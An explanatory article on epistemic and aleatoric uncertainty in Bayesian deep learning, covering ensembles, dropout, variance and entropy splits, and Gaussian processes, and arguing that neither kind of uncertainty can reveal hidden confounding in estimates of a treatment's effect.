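# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian deep learning, and why they cannot reveal hidden confounding

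## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and what is a hidden confounder?

A prediction can have two kinds of uncertainty, epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function describes how outcomes depend on the measured variables. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that would remain, given those measurements, even if we knew that function. Bayesian deep learning, the branch of machine learning that puts probabilities on what neural networks have learned, estimates both.

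Such estimates are useful in medicine, where a program that recommends treatments should withhold a recommendation when it has little evidence. But the program must also estimate the treatment's effect, not just predict who will recover. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both who receives the treatment and who recovers, and it can make a useless drug look effective. Without further assumptions, neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty can reveal that such a variable is present.

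### Predictions and the functions behind them

An ordinary neural network takes measurements and outputs one prediction. A probabilistic prediction is instead a distribution over possible outcomes, such as a 50 percent chance of rain or a mean blood pressure with a spread around it.

Even a full distribution over outcomes doesn't show how sure the forecaster is of it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) borrows an illustration from Kull and Flach. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent. On another day her best estimate may be 20 percent, but she is unsure of it because she has little data on similar days. The even chance of rain on the first day is aleatoric uncertainty, and her doubt about the 20 percent estimate is epistemic uncertainty.

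Hüllermeier and Waegeman also give a pure example of each kind. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, however much they know about coins, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it.

Bayesian methods measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of many plausible functions. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over functions before any data. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to functions that made the observed data probable and less to the others, which produces the posterior. In a Bayesian neural network the parameters determine the function, so a posterior over parameters is also a posterior over functions. A deep ensemble takes less computation. It trains several networks on the same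 task from different random starts and treats them as approximate draws from the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty is higher the more the plausible functions disagree in their predictions.

Jesson (2023), in *Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale*, uses a coin to show that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If you flip a fair coin ten times and estimate the probability of heads from the result, one run might give 0.8 and the next 0.4. The variance of a single flip is the aleatoric part, and it stays at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 however many flips you make. The variance of the estimates across runs is the epistemic part. It is 0.25/10 = 0.025 with ten flips per run and falls to 0.0025 with a hundred.

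A single averaged probability hides the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows the coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it, and so spreads belief evenly over every possible bias, both predict heads with probability one half. The difference hardly matters if they must bet now. It matters if they can wait, because watching a few flips first would help the second person but not the first.

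### Where the words come from

"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (National Academies, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2023). The distinction is nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. In Ian Hacking's account, which Daston (2007) reviews in *The History of Emergences*, the modern concept of probability took shape around 1660 and from the start meant both a degree of belief and a frequency in the world. Other historians have found ideas of evidence similar to those Hacking dates to 1660 in work from many centuries earlier. Blaise Pascal worked with both meanings. His work with Fermat on dividing the stakes of an interrupted game dealt with outcomes that vary from one play to the next, while his wager about God concerned a fact that either holds or does not (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011).

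Engineers adopted the distinction for assessing rare disasters. In the 1990s an American committee on earthquake hazard urged analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout their calculations. The panel that reviewed this advice, in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, was not persuaded that the line between them was clear. Suppose one analyst treats earthquakes in a region as random events with a steady rate, and another models an uncertain number of faults in uncertain places. The two analysts end up with about the same total uncertainty about future earthquakes, but the second labels far more of it epistemic. The panel also gave the example of a coin flip, where all the uncertainty is aleatory before the flip. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic, and a rational person's bet should not change.

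In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) built this dependence on the model into their definitions. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the explicit distinction in machine learning to two 2014 papers, Kull and Flach's paper with the weather forecaster and one by Senge and colleagues that applied the distinction to medical decisions. Kendall and Gal brought the distinction into deep learning in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. They described epistemic uncertainty as that "which can be explained away given enough data", and much of the field has since used that phrase as a definition.

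*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much more data we collect from the same source, and disappears only with data from a different one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues) objects more broadly that the usual view of the two kinds of uncertainty conflates things that need not match, including the process that generates the data and the uncertainty in a model's predictions.

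"Irreducible" is just as imprecise a label for aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of objects that overlap when only one feature is measured. In the overlap, nobody can tell which class an object belongs to, and collecting more objects with the same single feature will not help. Measuring a second feature may separate the classes completely. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore always depends on which features were measured. Predictions from medical records that omit something important about the patients will have more of it than predictions from fuller records.

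### What a treatment does

Suppose Jesson's coin is unfair, but a cheat's sleight of hand makes it look fair in every trial. The estimates then converge on the wrong answer, and more flips of the same sort only reduce the uncertainty around it. Estimates of treatment effects can go wrong in a similar way.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) studies patients who enter hospital with acute heart failure and then develop a kidney injury. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give them, and the right choice is often unclear. For each patient, hospital records contain covariates X (what the staff measured before the decision), a treatment T (1 if the patient received it, 0 if not) and an outcome Y. The aim is to learn from these records how the treatment affects the outcome.

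The standard way to say what "does" means uses potential outcomes. Every patient has two of them: Y¹, the outcome that would follow with treatment, and Y⁰, the outcome that would follow without it. The effect on that patient is Y¹ − Y⁰. No one can ever observe it, because each patient either receives the treatment or goes without. Researchers therefore aim for an average over similar people. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average of Y¹ − Y⁰ among people with the same covariates:

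CATE(x) = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x]

Here E stands for an average over the population, and the vertical bar for "among people with".

This average still involves two outcomes that nobody observes together for the same patient, so a few assumptions are needed to connect it to the records. Two are mostly technical and matter less than the others. The first is that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. The second is that the recorded outcome is Y¹ for a treated patient and Y⁰ for an untreated one.

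One assumption is overlap, which requires everyone's propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given their covariates, to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If doctors always treat patients of a certain description, the records contain no untreated patients of that description to learn from.

The other assumption is that there is no hidden confounding. Among people with the same covariates, which treatment a person received must be independent of that person's potential outcomes. Assigning treatment by coin toss would guarantee this, but doctors' judgement does not. If doctors steer the treatment towards patients who look sturdier, and nobody records sturdiness, the treated patients would have done better even without it. Sturdiness is then a hidden confounder, denoted U. The assumption is also called exchangeability, ignorability or unconfoundedness, which NHS England's *Common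 Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* lists as synonyms.

With these assumptions in place, the link to the records takes two steps. For the treated outcome,

E[Y¹ | X = x] = E[Y¹ | T = 1, X = x] = E[Y | T = 1, X = x]

The left equality holds because, without hidden confounding, treated people with covariates x have the same average Y¹ as all people with covariates x. The right equality holds because the recorded outcome of a treated person is Y¹. Overlap guarantees that there are treated people to average over. The same argument works for Y⁰ and the untreated, and subtraction gives

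CATE(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

The right-hand side contains only recorded quantities. The effect is now identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data, together with the assumptions, determines it uniquely. It is a difference between two conditional means, and a neural network can learn both by ordinary prediction. Only the assumptions justify interpreting this difference as causal, and Gutman and colleagues warn that no test on the data can establish that hidden confounding is absent.

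### A table of patients

In this example, 1,000 patients have the same recorded covariates (age group, diagnosis and test results). Half of them received a treatment. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.8 |
| Untreated | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.2 |

A recovery counts as 1 and a failure to recover as 0. The two conditional means are 0.8 and 0.2, so the apparent effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The propensity score is 0.5, so overlap is nearly ideal.

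Patients in the same row differ in outcome even though their records are identical. The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is the share of ones times the share of zeros, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 among the treated and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 among the untreated. This is the unexplained variance, the variance of the outcome among patients with the same measured inputs and treatment. A well-fitted model would report it as aleatoric uncertainty.

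Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, is small here. With 500 patients per row, the standard error of the recovery rate is about 0.018, so plausible functions must predict similar rates. With five patients per row and the same proportions, the aleatoric variance would still be 0.16, but the standard error would rise to about 0.18.

If there was no hidden confounding, the treatment raises the chance of recovery by about 60 percentage points, and a doctor should be eager to prescribe it. But the true effect could be much smaller if doctors were more likely to give it to healthier patients.

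### Three ways of not knowing

*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) groups the reasons for not knowing how a person responds to treatment by which requirement fails.

There may be no similar people in the data. Jesson and colleagues call this insufficient similarity, and it arises when a study is small or draws on a single hospital. For example, if everyone in the data is in their sixties, no one is similar to an 85-year-old patient.

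The data may include people similar to a given patient, but only under one of the treatments, which is called insufficient overlap. This can happen when poverty keeps some groups from ever getting a treatment. It becomes common when there are many covariates, because a detailed enough description of a patient often predicts which treatment the doctor chose.

The data may instead include plenty of similar people under both treatments but omit a variable that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Jesson and colleagues call this insufficient context, which is another name for hidden confounding. It is the only one of these problems that could affect the 1,000 patients in the table.

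They propose that a recommendation system should defer to a human expert, or fall back on a safe default, when any of these kinds of ignorance is large. They rely on disagreement between plausible functions to detect when people are missing from the data, either altogether or under one treatment. Functions that fit the data equally well tend to agree where there are data and differ where there are none, so disagreement is a reasonable sign that data are missing.

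Epistemic uncertainty does not reveal a hidden confounder. Jesson and colleagues plot an example in which functions sampled from the posterior agree closely near the training data, but all of them miss the true effect.

The remaining candidate is the unexplained variance. A hidden confounder influences the outcome, and Jesson and colleagues say that this influence shows up as unexplained variance. But they hold that, without further assumptions, it is generally impossible to identify which part of that variance comes from confounding, so they use bounds that depend on an assumed strength of hidden confounding. The claim to examine is that disagreement between functions addresses insufficient similarity and insufficient overlap, while unexplained variance does not show whether context is missing. In the table, the 0.16 in each row might come from sturdiness that also influenced whom the doctors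 treated, or from differences between patients that did not affect who received the treatment.

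## How do Bayesian networks and ensembles compute the two numbers?

A Bayesian network or an ensemble computes both numbers from the predictions of a set of functions. Each function predicts a mean outcome for a patient and how widely outcomes will scatter around that mean. The average predicted scatter is the aleatoric uncertainty, and how much the means differ across functions is the epistemic uncertainty.

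### A network that predicts its own noise

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay. An ordinary regression network outputs one number per patient, and training adjusts its parameters, or weights, until the average squared error is small. The output is then near the average stay of similar patients, but it doesn't indicate how much their stays vary.

In 1994 Nix and Weigend gave the network a second output. For a patient with covariates x, it outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together define a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over possible stays. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) still describes this as the standard approach. Maximising a probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which for one patient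 with outcome y is, up to a constant,

loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The network learns to predict the variance without being given its true value, so it needs no "uncertainty labels", as Kendall and Gal call them. If a patient stays two days longer than predicted, the squared error is 4. The loss is 2.00 with a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4, and 1.51 with a variance of 16. It is higher at 1 because a small variance inflates the squared-error term, and higher at 16 because a large variance inflates the log-variance term. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, here 4. When many patients share the same covariates, the best σ² is the average of their squared errors. If the predicted mean is right, that average is the unexplained variance.

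A variance must be positive, but a network's raw output can be any number. Kendall and Gal therefore have the network output log σ², which also avoids dividing by zero. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) instead pass the output through a function that is always positive and add a small constant, such as 0.000001.

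A network predicting a yes-or-no outcome needs no second output for the variance, because a predicted recovery probability of p implies a variance of p(1 − p). This is the formula that gave 0.16 in the patient table.

The Gaussian loss also affects how the network learns the mean. It divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so patients with a high predicted variance have less influence on it. Kendall and Gal welcome this because it limits the damage from wrong labels. But the loss treats a large error the same way whether the outcomes are noisy or the network hasn't learned the pattern yet.

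Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine wave with almost no noise. After ten million updates, it still failed to fit part of the wave and predicted a large variance there. This happened because regions that the network fitted early got a small variance and so a large weight, which left the badly fitted regions with less and less influence on training. With plain squared error as the loss, the network fitted the wave in about 100,000 updates.

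Seitzer and colleagues address this by multiplying each point's loss by σ²(x) raised to a power β, treating that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, while β = 1 makes every point count equally in fitting the mean. β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise. The problem persists. *Deep Heteroscedastic Regression* (2026) lists inaccurate means and inflated variances as frequent results of training both outputs together, and instead estimates the variance after training, from the network's internal features.

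The variance output therefore equals the unexplained variance only if the predicted mean is right. If the mean is off by one day for some group of patients, the best-fitting σ² for that group is too high by 1² = 1, so the model's error is counted as noise in the patients' outcomes.

### When one bell curve is not enough

A Gaussian has one peak, but outcomes sometimes cluster around two values. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the outcome is 10 sin x or 10 cos x with equal probability, plus noise with a variance of 1. At x = 0, the outcomes cluster around 0 and 10. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 5 and a variance of 26, so it peaks at a value that almost never occurs. A drug that cures half the patients and does nothing for the rest could also produce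 two clusters of outcomes.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest a mixture density network for cases where a single Gaussian is too restrictive. The network outputs a mean, a variance and a weight for each of several Gaussians, and training maximises the likelihood of the data under their mixture. Depeweg and colleagues instead feed the network an extra random input, which can also give the predicted distribution several peaks. A single Gaussian is enough if you only need the variance, because 26 is the correct variance at x = 0, but it gives the wrong probability for an event such as an outcome above 9.

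### Getting more than one function

One network trained in this way estimates aleatoric uncertainty but, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, gives no information about how far to trust its own probabilities. For that you need the posterior over its weights w given the data D, written p(w | D). The Bayesian prediction averages over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as p(D | w) p(w) / p(D). The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but the denominator is an integral over all settings, which nobody can compute for a network of realistic size. Most practical methods replace the exact average with one over a modest number of weight settings and differ in how they find those settings.

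Markov chain Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact answer. It takes random steps through the space of weights, following rules that ensure that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Researchers use one version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as the reference for judging faster methods, but it is too slow for most large networks.

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for every weight, for the member closest to the posterior. The closest member is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each weight then needs a mean and a variance, so the number of parameters doubles.

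Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at every step, originally to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted this training as approximate Bayesian inference. To apply this, you leave dropout on when making predictions and run the same patient's data through the network many times. Each run switches off different units and so uses a slightly different function. Training takes no more computation than usual. However, the dropout rate controls both the protection against overfitting and how much the runs disagree, so the epistemic number depends partly on a setting that someone may have chosen for another reason.

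The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of an ordinary trained network. The curvature of the loss sets the Gaussian's width, making it narrow in directions where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply. The full matrix of curvatures is enormous, so the most practical versions cover only the last layer. You can apply them to a network that someone else has trained, but they treat the earlier layers' weights as certain.

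A deep ensemble does not explicitly use a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five networks by default, each on the full data set but with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the data. The older way to make the networks differ is to train each one on a random resample of the data, but this worsened performance in their experiments. Such a resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct data points, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

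The costs below follow the comparison by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

| Method | What stands in for the posterior | Training cost | Cost of one prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws that approach the exact posterior | Very high | One pass per draw |
| Variational inference | A simple distribution, usually one Gaussian per weight | About twice that of one network | One pass per draw |
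| Dropout at test time | One network with random units switched off | One network | One pass per run |
| Last-layer Laplace | A Gaussian around the trained last-layer weights | One network, plus a curvature calculation | About one pass |
| Deep ensemble | Separately trained networks | One full training per member | One pass per member |

Deep ensembles have usually beaten variational inference and dropout in benchmarks, especially on data unlike the training set. Gillis and Trappenberg give the accepted explanation. A large network has many separate groups of good weight settings, with bad settings in between. Variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation usually describe only the area around one group. Networks trained from different random starts tend to end up in different groups, so their predictions differ more where the data allow different predictions. The comparison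 somewhat favors ensembles, because five networks use five times the computing power of one, and the advantage shrinks when researchers calibrate the individual networks properly.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Others have since argued that they approximate Bayesian inference. In Kirsch's version of the argument (*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, 2024), random starting weights and noisy training produce varied solutions, and the usual penalty on large weights acts as a prior.

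### Splitting the variance

Once you have several functions, you can split the variance exactly. Write μ_w and σ²_w for the mean and variance that the network with weights w predicts for one patient. Any variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so for a single network the average of Y² is σ²_w + μ_w². Average this over the networks, subtract the square of the overall mean, and rearrange:

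Var[Y] = E_w[σ²_w + μ_w²] − (E_w[μ_w])² = E_w[σ²_w] + Var_w[μ_w]

This is the law of total variance. The average noise variance, E_w[σ²_w], is the aleatoric part. The variance of the predicted means, Var_w[μ_w], is the epistemic part, which is zero when all the networks predict the same mean. Kendall and Gal apply this formula to repeated dropout runs, and it works equally well for ensemble members.

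Suppose three networks predict that a patient will stay 4, 5 and 6 days, with noise variances of 1, 1 and 4.

- The aleatoric part is the average noise variance, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.
- The overall mean is 5 days, so the epistemic part is ((4 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (6 − 5)²)/3 = 0.67.
- The total is 2.67.

These figures are in squared days. The square root of the total, about 1.6 days, is easier to interpret, but the square roots of the two parts (1.4 and 0.8 days) don't add up to it.

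Dividing by three assumes these networks are the whole set of plausible functions. If they are a sample from a larger posterior, the usual small-sample correction is to divide by two, which gives an epistemic part of 1. With five networks, the correction still increases the epistemic part by a quarter.

The networks in this example also differ in their noise estimates, since the last one predicts four times the variance of the others. The variance split averages the predicted variances and counts only differences between the predicted means as epistemic.

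### Splitting the entropy

Many outcomes are categories, such as a diagnosis, and have no natural mean. For these, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the possible outcomes. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Depeweg and colleagues take the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and the epistemic part is what remains:

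I(Y; w) = H(E_w[p(y | x, w)]) − E_w[H(p(y | x, w))]

This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It measures how much learning the right weights would reduce your uncertainty about the outcome, on average. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much seeing the outcome would reduce your uncertainty about the weights, on average.

Suppose two networks give a patient recovery probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.47 bits, and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53 bits.

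If both networks instead give 0.5, the average is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty is again 1 bit. But each network's prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

Because mutual information is symmetric, the epistemic part also measures how much an input's outcome is expected to reveal about the weights, so the best input to measure next is the one where the epistemic part is largest. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three artificial problems by repeatedly adding data where either the epistemic part or the total entropy was highest. After 150 rounds, they scored the models by the log-likelihood of new data, where higher is better. On a simulated control task, using the epistemic part gave 1.18, against 0.57 for total entropy. On data whose noise varied with the input, the scores were −1.79 and −1.92. On the two-peaked data, the choice made almost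 no difference (−2.04 against −2.06) because the total entropy and the epistemic part were high in the same places.

The choice of approximate posterior also mattered. The approximation that Depeweg and colleagues preferred gave a split similar to that from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but ordinary variational inference did not. Even a correct formula gives an unreliable split if the functions used to compute it are a poor sample of the plausible ones.

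### Where the two splits disagree

For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance version in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) averages p(1 − p) over the functions to get the aleatoric part and takes the variance of p to get the epistemic part. If two functions predict 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16, for a total of 0.25. The epistemic share is 64 percent, compared with 53 percent using entropy.

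When the networks disagree only slightly, a simple formula connects the two measures. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) derives it by expanding the entropy around the average prediction:

I(Y; w) ≈ ½ Σ_k Var_w[p_k] / p̄_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of outcome k, p̄_k is its average over the networks, and the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Dividing by p̄_k gives more weight to disagreement about rare outcomes. Two networks that put a patient's risk of death at 0.01 and 0.03 have the same variance as two that put it at 0.49 and 0.51, but the mutual information is about thirteen times as large for the first pair, where one estimate is three times the other.

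For continuous outcomes, Kirsch compares the measures assuming that every network predicts Gaussian noise of the same variance. The mutual information is then at most ½ log₂(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance). If the networks that predicted 4, 5 and 6 days all had a noise variance of 2, this upper bound would be 0.21 bits. Under that assumption, the two measures rise and fall together. Kirsch warns that they diverge when the predicted distributions have several peaks or heavy tails, or when the noise varies strongly.

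The variance split and the mutual information can give very different values for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network assigns probability 1 to a patient staying 5 days, and another assigns one half each to 3 days and 7 days. Both predict a mean of 5 days, so the epistemic part of the variance is zero. The averaged prediction gives 5 days a probability of one half and 3 and 7 days a quarter each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The networks' own entropies are 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5. The mutual information is the difference, 1 bit. This is the most that two equally weighted networks can produce, because any of the three possible outcomes would show which network was right.

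Entropy also has a limitation, because it ignores how far apart the predicted values are. If one network is certain of 4 days and another of 6, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the second network is instead certain of 40 days, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the epistemic variance rises from 1 to 324. That difference matters to a hospital planning its beds, so it should use the variance. Entropy is the better choice for uncertainty about which of several diagnoses is correct.

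### What random starts leave out

Every network in a deep ensemble is trained on the same data, so it is surprising that ensembles measure uncertainty due to limited data so well. Jain and Bates (2025) asked why in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They took a frequentist view, in which the right weights are fixed and uncertainty means how much the fitted model would change if someone repeated the whole study.

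They began with the Bayesian mutual information and showed that, for a large number n of data points, it is approximately

(1/2n) Σ_k σ²_k / p_k

where p_k is the true probability of outcome k and σ²_k/n is the variance of its estimate. For the 500 treated patients in the table, σ²_k is p(1 − p) for both outcomes and the formula reduces to 1/(2n), or 0.0014 bits. The aleatoric part, the entropy of a 0.8 chance of recovery, is 0.72 bits. With five patients the epistemic part would be roughly 0.14 bits, although a large-sample formula is only a rough guide for so few.

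The bootstrap imitates a repeated study by giving the existing data points random weights and fitting the model again. Jain and Bates prove that the mutual information across such refitted models approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows. They divide this mutual information into a part from reweighting the data and a part from the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the data. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) had already divided the variance in a similar way.

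Jain and Bates measured both parts on two collections of photographs, a set of skin-lesion images and a set of news articles. For three of these tasks, they trained 110 networks each, ten on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions. On average, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. Ordinary deep ensembles reproduced 83 to 94 percent of the seed part and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture the larger share of the epistemic uncertainty.

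The experiments support that conclusion for these four tasks, but the link to the Bayesian value is weaker. The proofs assume plenty of data, a model family that contains the true model, and weights that the data could determine. Jain and Bates admit that the last two assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

A deep ensemble can miss epistemic uncertainty even when data are scarce. Suppose the patient table had only five treated patients, all with the same covariates, and four of them recovered. Every network that fully minimises the loss would predict 0.8, whatever its starting weights, so the ensemble would report almost no epistemic uncertainty about a recovery rate estimated from five people. Bootstrap resampling of the same five patients would give estimated rates with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

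The size of the epistemic uncertainty also depends on the networks themselves. Kirsch grouped networks into small ensembles and measured how much the groups' averaged predictions disagreed. As the groups grew larger, the disagreement shrank towards zero without any new data. Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single wide network. In ensembles trained on handwritten digits, making the networks 128 times wider cut the gap in mutual information between unfamiliar and familiar images from 0.188 to 0.100, yet the wider networks were slightly better at telling the two kinds of image apart. It is therefore safer to compare patients' epistemic uncertainty under one model than to treat its size as an absolute measure of ignorance.

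## Why do plausible functions disagree where data are sparse?

An observed outcome makes a function less plausible only if the function predicts it badly, so functions that fit the data can still disagree where there are few observations. Suppose a hospital has recovery times for patients aged 40 to 70. A function that is far off for 55-year-olds makes those records improbable, so Bayes' rule gives it little weight. But two functions that make the same predictions for ages 40 to 70 make the records equally probable, even if one predicts ten days for a 90-year-old and the other predicts forty.

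If functions f and g give the same predictions at every recorded input, their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

p(f | D) / p(g | D) = p(f) / p(g)

How plausible f is relative to g therefore depends only on the prior, not on the data D. Priors usually favour smooth functions, so the records still narrow the predictions for a 72-year-old, but much less for a 90-year-old.

### A straight-line fit

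For a straight line, we can calculate the disagreement exactly. Suppose outcomes follow a true line plus noise with variance σ², and we have outcomes at n inputs with mean x̄. Write the line as

y = a + b(x − x̄)

Least squares estimates the height a by the average outcome and the slope b by Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² measures the spread of the inputs. Because of the noise, both estimates would differ in another data set.

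- The height is an average of n outcomes, so its variance is σ²/n.
- The slope gives each outcome a weight of (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. The squares of these weights add up to 1/Sxx, so its variance is σ²/Sxx.
- The deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, so the errors in the height and the slope are uncorrelated.

The fitted value at a new input x* is the estimated height plus (x* − x̄) times the estimated slope. Its variance is therefore

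σ²(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Penn State's *Lesson 8* has the full proof. With a flat prior over a and b and a known noise variance, this is also the posterior variance of the line at x*, which is the epistemic uncertainty there.

With 100 evenly spaced points on [−1, 1] and a noise variance of 1, Sxx is about 34. The variances are below, with those for a larger data set for comparison.

| | 100 points | 10,000 points |
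| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the fitted value at x = 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Variance of the fitted value at x = 1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Variance of the fitted value at x = 3 | 0.27 | 0.0028 |
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 |

The variance grows away from the data because an error in the slope moves the line more at greater distances. With 100 points, the slope has a standard error of 0.17, and an error of that size moves the line by 0.17 at x = 1 and by 0.51 at x = 3.

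A hundred times more data makes the variance of the fitted value about a hundred times smaller everywhere, including at x = 3, where there are still no points. The noise doesn't shrink, so the total variance of a new outcome at x = 3 falls only from 1.27 to 1.003.

Total uncertainty can hide a large increase in epistemic uncertainty. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* fits a line relating skin cancer death rates to latitude in 49 American states. At 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude of about 39.5, the 95 percent interval for the mean death rate spans 11 deaths per 10 million people. At 28 degrees, near the southern edge of the data, it spans 30. But the interval for a single new location widens only from 78 to 82, because most of its width comes from noise.

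### Gaussian processes and neural networks

A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions. Instead of choosing a formula such as a line, you choose a kernel k, which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. Usually the covariance is high for nearby inputs and fades with distance. After noise-free observations at inputs X, the variance of the function at x* is

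k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x*)

as in the University of Trieste's *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes*. The left-hand term is the prior variance, and the other term is the reduction due to the data.

Suppose the prior variance is 1, the covariance at distance d is exp(−d²/2), and there is a single observation. The formula then gives a variance of 1 − exp(−d²) at distance d from it. The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

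With a kernel like this, the variance levels off at its prior value, whereas for a straight line it grows without limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) uses this property to make decision trees less confident when they extrapolate. It fits a Gaussian process in each leaf, so predictions far from the leaf's training data return to the prior mean and their variance rises towards the prior variance. A Gaussian process's uncertainty far from all data therefore depends on a prior variance that someone chose or that a fitting procedure set from data elsewhere.

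Once the kernel is fixed, the epistemic uncertainty depends only on where the inputs are, because the outcomes don't appear in the variance formula. The same is true of the straight line if the noise variance is known. A surprising outcome changes the prediction, but it doesn't make the functions disagree more.

Neural networks disagree for much the same reason. The training loss measures errors only at the training inputs, so it doesn't force networks with different weights to make the same predictions elsewhere. Their shared architecture and the usual penalty on large weights limit how much they differ. The prior of a Bayesian network also approaches a Gaussian process as the network gets wider, so researchers can check an approximate method against an exact calculation.

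*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) made that comparison with pairs of data clusters placed at random in a five-dimensional space. The exact Gaussian process was more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Dropout and the usual form of variational inference did not reproduce this pattern in networks with one hidden layer. Their uncertainty was often lower between the clusters than at them, so these methods can fail to indicate a gap in the data.

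### Functions outside the family

The disagreement is only among functions that the model class and prior allow. Penn State says its formula applies only when the input is within the range of the data and the true relation is linear. The calculation at x = 3 uses an input outside that range, so it is valid only if the relation stays linear that far.

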